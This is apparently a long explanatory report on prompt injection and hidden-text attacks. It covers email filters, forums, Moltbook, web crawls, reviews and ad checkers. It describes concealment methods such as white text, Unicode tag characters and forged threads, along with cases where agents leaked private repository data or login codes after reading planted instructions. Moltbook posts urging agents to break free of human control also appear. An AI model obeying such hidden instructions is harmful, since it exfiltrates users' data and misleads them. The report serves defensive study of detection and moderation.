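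Sublime's product caught both scams. In the cloud storage scam, it detected the impersonated brand, urgent language, suspicious links and a sender who had never written to the recipient. The hidden text didn't remove any of those signs. In the insurance scam, Sublime's AI analyst also identified the irrelevant story as an attempt to evade spam filters. Sublime chose to publish these examples and gave no count of similar emails that got through, so they don't show how well its filter handles dilution in general.

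### Whether dilution is prompt injection

Bertiger and Wescott call both cases indirect prompt injection. They define prompt injection broadly, as extra text that confuses an AI model into doing something unintended, and the kind they see most often is meant to make malicious mail look harmless. This usage has some justification because when a filter uses a language model, the email becomes part of the model's prompt, and harmless padding can change the verdict just as an instruction could. A defender who looks for hidden text may also find both.

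But the Adidas text contains no instructions for a model to follow. Under Gibney's narrower definition, indirect injection happens when a model accepts outside content as part of its original prompt. A filter misled by a newsletter has treated the newsletter as evidence about the email, as it should, but has weighed that evidence badly. The trick also works on naive Bayes, which can't follow instructions. "Dilution" is therefore a clearer name, and Hackread's *Scammers Use Hidden Text to Bypass AI Email Filters in Phishing Scams* uses the verb "dilute" for the same effect.

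What people call an attack affects the statistics. Bertiger and Wescott say that prompt injection in its "headline form", which tells a model to ignore its instructions, makes up less than 1% of what they see, but they don't specify the total. Hackread applied the figure to the hidden-text scams and described it as a share of traffic, which the original post doesn't support. Someone who counted the Adidas email as a blocked prompt injection could also conclude that Sublime's filter stops attacks like the supplier's, when it had caught a cloud storage scam.

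Filters that use language models can also face real prompt injection, because a model that can understand the fourth paragraph can also follow an instruction addressed to the filter. Apostol (2025), in *Gmail Hidden Prompts Suggest Attackers Attempt AI Prompt Injection*, reports a phishing campaign that warned Gmail users about expiring passwords and carried hidden instructions, apparently meant for automated security tools. *Phishing Email Detection Using Large Language Models* created 1,134 test cases of this type by adding six kinds of instruction to 189 phishing emails.

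The same problem affects language models that check websites for phishing. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026) placed instructions in phishing pages and found that even state-of-the-art models remained vulnerable, in controlled tests and on real phishing sites.

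## Hidden text as a warning sign

The purchasing manager might read the fourth paragraph of the supplier's email, notice the request to forward the thread to a stranger, and delete the message or call the supplier. Many attackers therefore hide the payload from people but leave it readable to software. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* gives evading human analysts and security scanners as another reason to hide it.

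An email can hide text because its source can contain words that don't appear on the page a person sees. The source holds the text and the HTML code that sets its size, color and position, and the mail program uses both to draw the page. An assistant often receives text extracted from the source, which may include white words on a white background, words too small to see, or HTML comments, which mail programs don't display.

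Invisible characters are another way to hide text. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes a set of "tag" characters that mirror ordinary letters, digits and punctuation. They were originally meant to mark the language of a text but are now rarely used for that. Most fonts draw nothing for them, so a whole sentence of tag characters is invisible, yet some models can still read it. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* describes how Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, followed instructions written this way until Sourcegraph fixed the problem. Researchers call the technique ASCII smuggling, after the older character set that the tags copy.

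### An old spammers' trick

Spammers hid text long before language models existed. Mimecast's *Prompt injection vs. scanner evasion* lists white-on-white text, zero-width characters and lookalike letters among the techniques senders developed to defeat pattern-matching scanners. Mimecast, which sells email security, says most of the hidden text security teams see today is still meant to evade scanners and contains no instruction for an AI.

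Talos, Cisco's threat research group, calls the practice "hidden text salting" in *Too salty to handle*. It found hidden text in message bodies, headers, attachments and the preview line that an inbox displays beside the subject. Hidden content was far more common in spam and other threats than in legitimate email. The Adidas newsletter text that Bertiger and Wescott found in the cloud storage scam was a typical case, hidden in a font of size zero.

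Filters therefore have a reason to look for hidden text, whatever it contains. If an attacker hides the fourth paragraph, the manager is less likely to notice it, but a filter is more likely to detect it. In the naive Bayes example, the supplier's email had odds of 0.108 to 1 of being spam. Suppose that hidden text appears in 30% of spam and 3% of ordinary mail (invented figures), a ratio of 10. Hiding the paragraph would then raise the odds to 1.08 to 1, or a 52% chance of spam. A feature that ordinary mail almost never contains might have a ratio of 500, which would raise the odds to 54 to 1, or a 98% chance.

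Legitimate emails also contain hidden text. Many newsletters hide their preview line in the body, and designers hide some elements on small screens, so a filter that blocked every email with hidden text would block a lot of harmless mail. *Exploring Content Concealment in Email* (2024) reports that filters commonly use rules that each adjust the likelihood that a message is malicious. It also warns that a motivated attacker can run pilot tests against commercial filters, which could reveal how much hidden text a filter tolerates.

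### Four ways to find it

The most direct check compares an email's HTML source with what it displays. The filter uses the size, color and position of each piece of text to decide whether a person would see it, and can then examine the hidden text. A short hidden preview line about a summer sale is normal, but a hidden request to forward a thread is suspicious. The check is difficult because HTML offers many ways to hide text, and the filter has to recognize each of them.

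Character recognition avoids that problem. The filter renders the message as a mail program would, then reads the text from an image of it. Microsoft's Defender can do this. The result contains only what a person sees, however the sender has styled the source. This works well against spammers who disguise words, because the words come out whole. But a hidden payload doesn't appear in the image, so the filter will find it only if it also compares the image's text with the source.

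A third check, normalisation, converts text to a standard form by deleting invisible characters and replacing unusual ones. Microsoft recommends doing this before any filter searches for suspicious words, and again before the text reaches an AI assistant. The second pass can protect the assistant even if the filter misses the attack, because it deletes any payload written in tag characters. But a filter that deletes these characters without recording them loses a warning sign.

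The last check flags characters that rarely appear in ordinary text. GitHub (2025) does this outside email by showing a warning on any file that contains hidden Unicode text. The warning doesn't indicate the text's purpose. GitHub advises the reader to open the file in an editor that reveals the characters and decide whether they are necessary.

The checks have different blind spots, depending on how the attacker presents the fourth paragraph:

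| Check | White text | Tag characters | Plain view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing source with display | Finds the paragraph | Finds it if the filter knows these characters are invisible | Finds no difference |
| Character recognition alone | Misses the paragraph | Misses the paragraph | Reads it as ordinary text |
| Normalisation | Leaves it in place | Removes it | Leaves it in place |
| Flagging rare characters | Finds nothing unusual | Flags the message | Finds nothing unusual |

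The same checks can work on web pages, CVs and academic papers, where people also hide prompts.

### Microsoft's search for hidden instructions

Microsoft has tried the last check on a very large volume of real mail. *ASCII smuggling crosses over from AI prompt injection to phishing evasion* (Kochavi and Wolstencroft, 2026) describes a signature, or pattern-matching rule, that looked for tag characters in email to find hidden instructions for AI models. Microsoft developed it while working on Defender's protection against prompt injection.

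The first version kept flagging legitimate messages, all of which contained the flag emoji of England, Scotland or Wales. Unicode builds these emojis from a plain flag followed by tag characters that spell a region code, such as "gbwls" for Wales. The researchers excluded the flags, but most of the remaining matches were harmless too. They came from security gateways and mailbox providers, or from researchers who were forwarding or testing examples of the technique.

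The tuned signature matched about 21,000 messages on Sunday, February 8, 2026, and more than 1.3 million the next day. The weekend explains little of the jump, because matches had also been low throughout the previous week.

The volume peaked at 2.37 million messages on February 26. It almost disappeared every weekend, a pattern typical of scheduled bulk mail. By late March, weekday volume had fallen by about 80%. It dropped sharply again after May 15, though a few matches continued into mid-June.

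About 96% of the flagged messages came from senders with finance-themed domain names, which the attacker built from a small set of words such as "capital", "boost" and "funding". The researchers counted 148 of these domains on the first day.

When they examined a sample of the messages, they found phishing emails that offered people business loans and lines of credit, with no instructions for an AI. This was the campaign mentioned earlier, which hid words such as "funding" from filters by splitting them with a single invisible character. A naive Bayes filter would then leave the high ratio for "funding" out of its calculation. The trick can confuse even neural classifiers, which first split text into tokens and may not recognise the pieces of a broken word.

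The security company IRONSCALES separately described an email that used the same trick on words such as "credit" and "rates". The email came from a seven-month-old domain and passed SPF, DKIM and DMARC. Its sender used ActiveCampaign, a legitimate email marketing platform, as did the campaign Microsoft tracked. Mail from such a platform benefits from the good reputation its honest customers have built.

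Microsoft shared its findings with ActiveCampaign before publishing them. The company replied that when it tested the technique on its own moderation systems, messages with invisible characters received the "same moderation verdicts as their unobfuscated equivalents", and that heavy use of the characters counted as suspicious in itself. But the platform still sent millions of these messages, so its systems may have been passing the loan offers with or without the invisible characters.

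The attackers used invisible characters during one phase of a longer campaign. The Hacker News' *Phishing Campaign Sends Millions of Emails Using Invisible Unicode to Evade Filters* (2026) notes that the security company Fortra had described the campaign in September 2025, when the attackers were sending AI-generated phishing messages to people applying for US small business loans. The campaign continued after the attackers largely stopped using tag characters, so it evidently did not depend on them. Microsoft doesn't say why they stopped.

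### One quiet email among millions

Defender's other layers flagged over 99% of the messages without relying on the tag characters. They used the reputation of the sender, IP address, domain and links, as well as authentication checks, text classifiers and tests for impersonated brands.

An attacker who sent injected instructions the same way would probably face the same layers. Bulk mail from new domains, with links and a repeated sales pitch, looks suspicious whether or not it contains a payload. The result is therefore good evidence that attackers can't cheaply send hidden instructions to millions of mailboxes.

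The 99% figure is much weaker evidence about a single injected email like the supplier's, which lacks nearly all the signs that exposed the loan campaign. It doesn't estimate the chance that Defender would stop that email. The sampled messages contained no AI instructions, so the figure doesn't measure recall for prompt injection.

Even for the loan campaign, a small remainder could be many emails, since one percent of the first day's 1.3 million messages is 13,000. Other checks, including the signature itself, may have caught some or all of the remainder. The loan sender loses nothing when a person ignores the offer, but an attacker who wants one company's price negotiations needs only one email to arrive.

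The tag-character signature is more useful against a quiet attack because one hidden sentence is enough to trigger it, regardless of volume. But on a day like February 8, an injected email would be one of about 21,000 matches, most of them harmless. Because ordinary mail so rarely contains these characters, the signature would have a very low false positive rate, but it would also have very low precision for prompt injection.

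A filter could improve its precision by decoding the characters. The Welsh flag decodes to a short region code, and the loan campaign's separator decodes to a space. A payload decodes to a sentence, which an injection detector can then scan.

### An invoice addressed to two readers

In October 2026, Sublime found a fraud that used tag characters to hide an instruction for an AI agent. The company published its account, "Invoice fraud campaign adds prompt injection aimed at email AI agents", on October 26. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes the case in detail.

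The emails, which Sublime observed on October 22, went mostly to financial controllers and used ordinary invoice fraud tactics aimed at a person. They included an invoice for about $88,000 that appeared to come from a North American cybersecurity company. The sender posed as a co-founder or chief executive of the target organisation, added a fake chain of earlier replies, and offered a 10% discount that was about to expire.

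The source also contained an instruction to forward the email, with its attached invoice, to an address that appeared to belong to the target's accounts payable department. The attacker had hidden the instruction in two ways, by writing it in tag characters and by putting those characters in an HTML element styled to be white, tiny and zero-sized. Either method would have hidden it from the controller. The attacker may have used the tag characters to keep scanners from finding words such as "forward".

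This closely resembles the supplier's fourth paragraph, except that the invoice would stay inside the company, so a rule against forwarding mail to outsiders would not stop it. If the agent obeyed, accounts payable would receive the invoice from the financial controller's mailbox, which might make it more convincing than the same invoice from a stranger.

Sublime tested the email on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summary, and some recognised the injection and recommended reporting the message. Trent doesn't report that any model forwarded the invoice or that anyone lost money. The case is evidence that criminals are trying the technique, but not that it works.

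The concealment helped Sublime detect the emails. Its product picked up the hidden instruction in the HTML and the tag characters, along with a suspicious financial request from an untrusted sender, signs of business email compromise in a first message, and the fake thread. Writing the instruction in plain view would have removed the first two signals but not the others, which came from the invoice fraud. The supplier's email has none of them.

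Attacks of this kind appear to have been rare until recently. In June, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that almost all the prompt injection Sublime was seeing tried to make AI security tools classify an email as harmless. That count uses Sublime's broad definition of prompt injection. Sublime calls attacks on an email agent "direct" and attacks on a security tool's verdict "indirect", so its figures for "indirect" injection don't cover the October invoices.

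### A fake thread in plain view

Checks for hidden text fail if the attacker hides nothing. Forcepoint tested such an attack in September 2026, a month after hidden HTML misled Gibney's summariser in all ten runs of an earlier experiment. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* that Gibney's team forged messages in an email thread and included no text that resembled a command to an AI.

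The researchers prepared six test emails. Some showed the forged content in plain view, some pushed it down the page with 30 blank lines, and some hid it. *AIメール要約は隠しテキストなしでも偽情報に誘導可能* (三村, 2026), a Japanese report on the same research, lists 60 runs across six conditions. The summary could include false amounts and times from the forged thread even when the email contained no hidden text.

In the supplier's email, the equivalent would be a quoted reply in which one of the manager's colleagues appears to accept a higher price. The assistant might then report that the company had agreed to it. Comparing the source with the display would show no difference, character recognition would read the quotation as normal correspondence, and normalisation would have nothing to remove. The blank lines are slightly more conspicuous. A filter could treat a long gap as suspicious, although the text below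 it is still visible to anyone who scrolls down.

Ahmed calls the attack indirect prompt injection, but a summariser that repeats a false price is using false information, not following an instruction. The manager might believe the false price too. Still, a check for hidden text would also let through a real instruction in plain view, such as the supplier's fourth paragraph.

Some products look for fake threads directly. Palo Alto Networks' *Email mimics replies or forwards without an actual ongoing conversation* describes a rule for Microsoft 365 mail that flags an email whose subject or body looks like a reply or forward when no real conversation exists. An investigator can then check the headers, which in a genuine reply normally identify the message being answered.

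Palo Alto Networks rates this alert only "Informational" in severity. Harmless mail can also trigger such a rule, for example when someone pastes an old exchange into a new message. Sublime used the fake thread in the invoice fraud as one signal among several, and such a check is probably not reliable enough to use alone. An attacker who has taken over the supplier's mailbox can avoid the check by replying to a real thread, since the headers will then be genuine.

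## Moderation of posts, comments and web pages

An attacker can also post the fourth paragraph publicly and wait for an agent to read it. Suppose the purchasing manager asks the assistant to compare packaging suppliers, and it opens a forum thread on the subject. One commenter gives sensible advice about cardboard, then asks any AI assistant reading the thread to forward its user's latest supplier emails to an outside address. No email gateway handles this text, so the forum's moderation would have to stop it.

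### How a platform handles a comment

Large platforms usually moderate in tiers. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (Yang, Malloy and colleagues, 2026) describes how an automated moderator first labels each post safe or unsafe, and the platform may then send uncertain cases to a person. The automated moderator is typically a toxicity classifier, which looks for hate speech, threats, harassment, sexual content and similar abuse. Spam checks look at signals such as links, repeated posts and the age of the account.

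A forum might publish anything with a toxicity score below 0.3, block anything above 0.9 and have a person review the rest (these figures are invented). The cardboard comment is polite and might score 0.02, so the forum would publish it without a moderator seeing it.

Readers can still report a prompt injection, but only if they can see the request and find it odd, so an attacker who hides the text avoids most reports. Reports also take time. *Agents in the Wild* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) found that the median post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, received its first comment after 16 seconds. An injection posted there could reach many agents before a moderator opened the first report. On an ordinary forum, an agent may not read the post until months later, in which case removing it within a day or two would protect the agent.

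When a comment is reported, a moderator checks it against the platform's rules and can leave it up, hide it, delete it or suspend the account that posted it.

### Rules that could cover a payload

A platform's rules can cover a prompt injection payload without mentioning AI. GitHub's acceptable use policies forbid content that directly supports unlawful attacks causing technical harm, which seems to include a comment that tries to steal email through someone's AI assistant. Reddit forbids interfering with the normal use of its site, but this rule fits such a comment less well because the damage happens in the victim's mailbox. Reddit's rule against spam would apply if the attacker posted the same comment in many threads. On Wikipedia, any editor can delete such text from an article because it doesn't belong in an encyclopedia, whatever its purpose.

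The harder problem is noticing the payload and judging its intent. A blanket ban on instructions addressed to AI would also catch people who use them to expose automated accounts, for example by asking any AI in a discussion to include a particular word in its reply. It could catch security tutorials too, since they quote payloads as examples.

### ShieldGemma as an injection detector

Platforms could ask their moderation models to look for injections as well as abuse. Shi, Lin and colleagues tried this in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) with ShieldGemma, a Google content moderation model. They gave it a rule that a chatbot may follow instructions only from its user, then asked whether the chatbot's response broke that rule. The attacks were emails designed to make Gemini 1.5, which Google has long since replaced, send a user's passport number to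 the attacker.

ShieldGemma detected 64% to 89% of the attacks on the smaller version of Gemini 1.5, depending on how the researchers generated them, and 96% to 98% of those on the larger version. It detected only 60% of one type of attack and 47% of another when the researchers developed the attacks against a different model and reused them on the larger version.

ShieldGemma's false positives were too common for practical use. The researchers combined 1,000 spam emails that contained no injection with ten user requests. It flagged 31.1% of these cases with the larger Gemini and 82.1% with the smaller one.

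Shi and colleagues think this happened because ShieldGemma was trained to flag unsafe content, some of which resembles spam. They concluded that a classifier needs to be trained specifically to detect prompt injection to achieve a low false positive rate. In another of their tests, ShieldGemma raised no false alarms on a set of ordinary emails, which supports their explanation. But that test used a different chatbot, so the type of email may not be the only reason for the difference.

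Some of these false alarms would do a forum little damage, because it wants to remove spam anyway. But a forum may not match the detection rates, because ShieldGemma had a rule specific to injection and could see the chatbot's response, which often revealed the attack. A forum has to judge the cardboard comment before any agent has responded to it. With only its usual rules about abuse, ShieldGemma would have been unlikely to flag a polite request.

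### Ten moderation systems on real chatbot failures

In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ten moderation systems on 68 published conversations in which a chatbot had misbehaved. The failures ranged from invented facts to hate speech. The researchers also wrote a corrected version of each conversation to measure false positives.

Some of the cases involved prompt injection, but the user typed the instruction into the chat, for example to make a company's chatbot swear or promise free products. Le Jeune and colleagues place these cases in a category called operational disruption, which makes up about a tenth of the incidents, and give no separate detection rate for it. The results therefore show how moderation systems handle a mixture of chatbot failures and do not measure how often they detect planted payloads.

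| System | Harmful conversations flagged | Corrected conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 7 of 68 (10%) | 0 of 68 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 of 68 (12%) | 0 of 68 |
| ShieldGemma | 24 of 68 (35%) | 12 of 68 (18%) |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 of 68 (49%) | 1 of 68 (1%) |
| Lakera | 38 of 68 (56%) | 33 of 68 (49%) |
| LLM Guard | 52 of 68 (76%) | 35 of 68 (51%) |

The last column divides the false alarms by the 68 corrected conversations, so its percentages differ from the published false positive rates, which divide by all flagged conversations.

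Perspective and OpenAI Moderation, which score text for abuse, raised no false alarms but missed about 90% of failures. Azure did much better, partly because the researchers also turned on its separate injection detector. Lakera also includes an injection detector, but it flagged nearly half of the corrected conversations.

General-purpose language models did best. When given descriptions of the hazards, GPT-4o flagged 61 of the 68 failures and 5 of the corrected conversations. A platform could use a language model to look for comments that give orders to AI assistants. This would cost more to run than a small classifier, and an injected prompt could target the moderating model itself, as some phishing emails already do.

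### A GitHub issue and a Reddit comment

The GitHub attack mentioned earlier comes from Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025). A GitHub issue is a bug report or request attached to a software project, and anyone with an account can normally open one on a public project. The researchers created a public project for a Pac-Man game and several private projects, then posted an issue containing a payload on the public one. They then asked an agent running Claude 4 Opus to look at the game's open issues.

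The agent read the payload, collected information from the private projects and published it in a pull request, a proposed change to the public project's code. The leaked details included the names of private projects and the owner's salary and plan to move to South America. By default, the application asks the user to approve each action, but Invariant Labs notes that many users choose to always allow them.

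Invariant Labs published the attack on May 26, 2025, and doesn't report that GitHub or anyone else removed the issue. The researchers owned the project, so they had no reason to delete it themselves. The demonstration shows that GitHub let the issue appear, but not how long it would have stayed open on a busy project whose maintainers read new issues and close strange ones.

GitHub (2025) acknowledged in August that public issues and comments can contain instructions that trick agents. Its new protection scans what agents send to and receive from public projects for secrets such as passwords and access tokens. This doesn't remove the malicious instructions, but it can stop the theft of those secrets. It probably wouldn't have stopped the Invariant Labs demonstration, because a scan for secrets of this kind wouldn't flag a salary.

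Also in August 2025, researchers at the browser company Brave demonstrated a similar attack through a Reddit comment. They hid the payload behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks it. When a user asked Comet, an AI browser from Perplexity, to summarise the page, Comet found the user's email address and a one-time login code in Gmail and posted both in a reply to the comment. Brave was testing the browser rather than Reddit's moderation, so the demonstration doesn't show whether Reddit would have removed a real attacker's comment.

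### Injection posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026 as a place for AI agents to post, comment and vote, provides a much larger sample of attempts. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (Gautam, Olstad and colleagues, 2026) covers 2.6 million posts from the site's first 78 days. Of these, 9,247 (0.35%) matched at least one of 11 patterns associated with prompt injection. They came from 1,746 agents, an average of about five posts each.

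The count is approximate because some of the patterns are fragments of commands that programs send to web services, which also appear in ordinary technical discussion, and Gautam and colleagues didn't measure how often the matches were correct. Zhang and colleagues searched the first nine days of the same archive with different patterns and classified only 3.7% of the attacks they found, about 590, as prompt injection. They put another 61.5% in a separate category for posts and comments that try to make agents send commands to web services. Together, the two categories contain about 10,400 items, more than Gautam and colleagues found in the posts from all 78 days.

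*When Agents Talk* (2026) describes a post that offered agents a new "skill" and a command that would save the poster's file among the agents' own instructions. Another post urged agents to upvote using their login tokens, and a third asked them to share their users' access keys.

There is no record of Moltbook removing any of these posts. The archive has no field for removals, and Gautam and colleagues call the site's agents an unmoderated population. Zhang and colleagues say that one popular post got past "standard content moderation", but they don't describe it. The platform evidently did little about ordinary spam, since 14.3% of the posts repeated a title that the same agent had already used. After two campaigns of automated posting on January 31, Moltbook added a CAPTCHA in early February to verify agents, but this kind of test checks who is posting and doesn't examine the text.

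The other agents sometimes acted as moderators. Zhang and colleagues classified 7.5% of the responses to attack posts as warnings or reports, 4.9% as compliance, and 17% as discussion of the attack as an interesting idea.

Attack posts also scored six times as high as other posts on average, but four posts that urged agents to break free of human control seem to account for more than half of the attack posts' total score. Votes may have been unreliable too, because another post published working code for exploiting a flaw in the voting system. So although the higher average could mean that Moltbook's ranking system promoted attack posts, it is a poor measure of how visible a typical payload was.

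### Web pages without a moderator

The owners of most websites can publish pages without anyone's approval. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts for prompt injections, covering about half of the October 2025 collection from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected servers, bringing the total to 15,387 injections on 11,722 pages.

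Site operators wrote 80.6% of the injections in the Common Crawl sample. Another 17.6% were in material contributed by other people, such as job adverts and marketplace listings. Only 220, or 1.8%, were in comments and similar posts by users.

That low figure could mean that moderation removes most payloads from comments, or that few people post them. Common Crawl also misses many places where people comment, because it generally can't read pages that require a login. A better test would be to post harmless payloads on several platforms and record how many stay up.

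The most common kind of payload told AI systems to produce garbage, such as random numbers, often to frustrate programs that copy a site's content. Others tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material, or tried to reveal that a visitor was a bot. Khodayari and colleagues found about 1,500 attempts to manipulate reputations, for example by demanding a positive review, and only 13 attempts to extract confidential data.

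Visitors had little chance to report these injections, even on sites with a way to do so, because they would rarely see them. About 70% were in places that a browser doesn't display, such as the technical headers a server sends with each page. Counting text hidden by the page's styling, 87% were invisible. Khodayari and colleagues could confirm that only 236, or 1.5%, were in plain view. Most of the rest had disappeared by the time they checked in January 2026.

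### How long the payloads lasted

Many of the injections were old. Khodayari and colleagues looked up earlier copies of the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive and checked whether each copy already contained an injection:

| Time before October 2025 | Archived copies that contained an injection |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 93% |
| 6 months | 77% |
| 12 months | 66% |

These figures probably overstate how long a typical payload lasts, because the sample includes only pages that still had an injection in October 2025. It leaves out injections that an owner or moderator had removed before then.

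The January check found that 1,583 of the 4,608 injections in pages' displayable content, or 34%, had disappeared after about three months. Khodayari and colleagues mention expired listings, changed forms and deleted content as reasons. They don't report how many disappeared because somebody recognised an injection, so the figure can't be used as a removal rate for moderation.

The payloads mostly failed when an AI model did read them. Khodayari and colleagues gave 100 of the pages to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 trials, or 1.6%. Small models that received only the plain text of the page followed it most often, in 8% of trials. The models couldn't use tools, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would have taken a harmful action.

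### Google's scan

In April 2026, Google reported a similar search of Common Crawl, which collects two to three billion pages a month. Google searched for common injection phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the intent of each match, and checked the results by hand. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

Google doesn't give the counts behind that percentage. A 32% rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200, which would suggest very different levels of danger. Google describes most of what it found as unsophisticated, with many pranks and experiments by individual site owners. It saw few attempts to steal data and no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025.

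The scan covered blogs, forums and their comments but left out most social media, because Common Crawl skips sites that require a login or forbid crawling. Google's 32% figure therefore doesn't cover the large platforms that invest most in moderation. The company plans a separate study of social media.

The security company Forcepoint published its findings the same week. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint found one payload with complete instructions for a PayPal payment, aimed at agents that can spend money. It also found the same templates on several domains and took this as a sign of organised tools. Neither company found evidence of a sophisticated, coordinated campaign.

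### What a search for known phrases misses

All three web studies began by searching for known phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions or sentences that begin by addressing an AI. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 such phrases. Phrase searches are a sensible way to search a billion pages, since running a language model on every page would cost too much.

Searching for phrases alone produces many false matches. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed only 12,075 of the 27,860 matches in Common Crawl, or about 43%. Many of the others were in tutorials, documentation or news articles about prompt injection. Google also found that most of its initial matches were harmless.

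Manual checks can remove false matches, but they can't recover payloads the search missed. The request in the cardboard comment, for an assistant to forward some emails, can be written without any of the standard phrases, so a search could miss it and count the forum thread as clean. Khodayari and colleagues also warn that their search could miss payloads in other languages, in images, in disguised text or on pages that show different content to AI agents.

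Recall is therefore unknown. The true number would be twice the count if the phrases appear in half of all payloads, and fifty times the count if they appear in one in fifty, so Khodayari and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound.

The search also affects what the payloads seem to have in common. Khodayari and colleagues found that 99% of the injections were direct commands to the model to change its task, and that 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. They suggest that defenders could achieve a lot by targeting these templates. But the search was for direct commands, so it would mostly find injections of that kind. The payloads they found do rely heavily on a few templates, but this may not be true of payloads the search missed.

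The payloads that such a search misses may be more effective than the ones it finds. In the email experiments by Wu and colleagues, false reports of a mail fault worked far more often than standard templates. If the same is true of web pages, a careful attacker would be more dangerous than the low success rate of the payloads in the crawl suggests.

### Search engines and hidden text

Search engines can make a page harder to find, though they can't remove it from the web. Google's spam policies forbid hidden text and links that exist to manipulate search rankings. A site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results, and an assistant that relies on the search engine would then be less likely to open it.

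The policy covers only some payloads. It could apply to a shop that hides instructions telling AI assistants to recommend its products, especially if the text also affects its search ranking. It applies less clearly to a hidden line that tells scrapers to produce random numbers. About half of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found were in server headers, which aren't part of the page's text. Only 18% were in page content that they confirmed was hidden by styling, the kind of hidden text that the policy most clearly describes. A payload in plain view, like the cardboard comment, doesn't break a rule against hidden text.

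No search engine appears to have published how many pages with payloads it has demoted. The web scans can't supply that number, because a page can be in Common Crawl without ranking well in a search engine.

A laboratory experiment gives some idea of what spam signals could do. In *SearchInject*, Zhou, Jing and colleagues (2026) added pages with injected instructions to a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. To make these pages rank highly, they used common search spam tricks, such as stuffing titles with search terms and copying text from relevant documents. Without a defense, the injected page was among the ten results passed to the language model in about 90% of cases, averaged over three search methods.

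| Filter | Injected page among the ten results | Change in ranking quality for ordinary pages |
|---|---|---|
| Search spam signals only | 14% | −0.111 |
| Signs of an instruction only | 42% | −0.007 |
| Both, combined with relevance | 15% | −0.001 |

Ranking quality is scored from 0 to 1 and averaged about 0.47 without a filter. Filtering on spam signals alone kept out most of the injected pages but lowered the quality of ordinary results by nearly a quarter. Filtering on signs of an instruction as well gave almost the same protection with very little loss of quality. The comparison is only rough because Zhou and colleagues used different false positive rates for the three filters.

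The experiment favors spam signals because every injected page used a spam trick to rank well. The cardboard comment doesn't need a trick if the forum thread already ranks well because of its other comments. Demoting the whole thread would also hide its useful advice, and would have no effect if the manager gave the assistant a direct link.

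## Screening of reviews, adverts, CVs, papers and software add-ons

Forums usually publish comments first and remove them later if someone objects. Advertising networks, employers, conferences and app stores more often hold a submission until it passes a check, as do many shops with customer reviews. This check can stop a malicious prompt before any other person or agent reads it, so how quickly agents read new material matters less.

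Screening helps only if it happens before the targeted model reads the payload. For example, a shopping assistant reads a product review after the shop has approved it. But in the recruiter's system described earlier, the targeted model is part of the check. The same problem can arise in the screening of adverts and research papers.

### Product reviews

Suppose a company that makes packing tape wants AI shopping assistants to recommend its brand. It buys a roll of a competitor's tape on a marketplace and leaves a review with three sentences about how well the tape sticks and a fourth asking any AI assistant comparing tapes to recommend the company's brand instead.

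Marketplaces built fake-review detection to catch paid or invented opinions, so it depends heavily on who wrote a review and when. It may check whether the account bought the product, how old the account is, and whether many reviews arrived at once. The tape review comes from a real buyer on an ordinary day, so it would pass these checks. Hundreds of reviews with the same fourth sentence would be much easier to spot.

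Other features of a shop may hinder an attacker by accident. If the review form accepts only plain text, the attacker can't use white or tiny lettering and has to leave the payload in view or rely on invisible characters. If a popular product has thousands of reviews, an assistant that reads only the twenty most helpful ones may never reach the payload.

The closest real cases come from sellers' own websites. *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026), by Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, Unit 42, describes a spa in Costa Rica whose page contained hidden text telling AI models to write only praise. Another page offered running shoes for $45 and tried to make agents buy them immediately by telling them they would otherwise fail a test. Unit 42 doesn't report that any agent bought the shoes. Because the owners published these pages themselves, the cases show that sellers have a motive to try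 prompt injection, but not how well a marketplace's screening works.

### An advert that addressed its reviewer

Advertising networks check adverts, and the pages they lead to, for banned goods, false claims and malware. An AI model can do some of this checking. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a scam page with hidden text aimed at such a model. Unit 42 believes this was the first real case of its kind.

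The page sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Its hidden text told the AI reviewer that a compliance team had already validated the advert and that the reviewer should approve it. Unit 42 counted 24 injection attempts on the page, with different ways of hiding the text and phrasing or encoding the instruction. Some appeared only after the page had loaded, so a scanner that read only the original source would miss them.

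Repeating the instruction can help the attacker because a checker might discard 23 copies and still read the 24th. But it also makes the page more conspicuous, since an honest shop has little reason to hide an approval notice in 24 places.

Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of this kind of attack succeeding against a deployed ad checker. It also doesn't say whether the scammers ever submitted this page to an advertising network, so the text may never have reached the kind of checker it was written for.

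Unit 42 published the web addresses involved and shared its findings with other security companies. Filters can now block those addresses by reputation, regardless of the hidden text, until the scammers move to new ones.

Checks for hidden text would have worked on this page, but they would miss many others. In Unit 42's data, 37.8% of the injected prompts were in plain view, often where visitors overlook them, such as in a page's footer. Khodayari and colleagues could confirm that a far smaller share were visible, but their search also covered server headers, which no visitor sees.

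### Hidden prompts in research papers

Peer reviewers judge whether a conference or journal should accept a paper. Some paste the paper into a chatbot and submit what it writes, often against the rules. Some authors hid instructions for those chatbots in their papers, which became public in July 2025.

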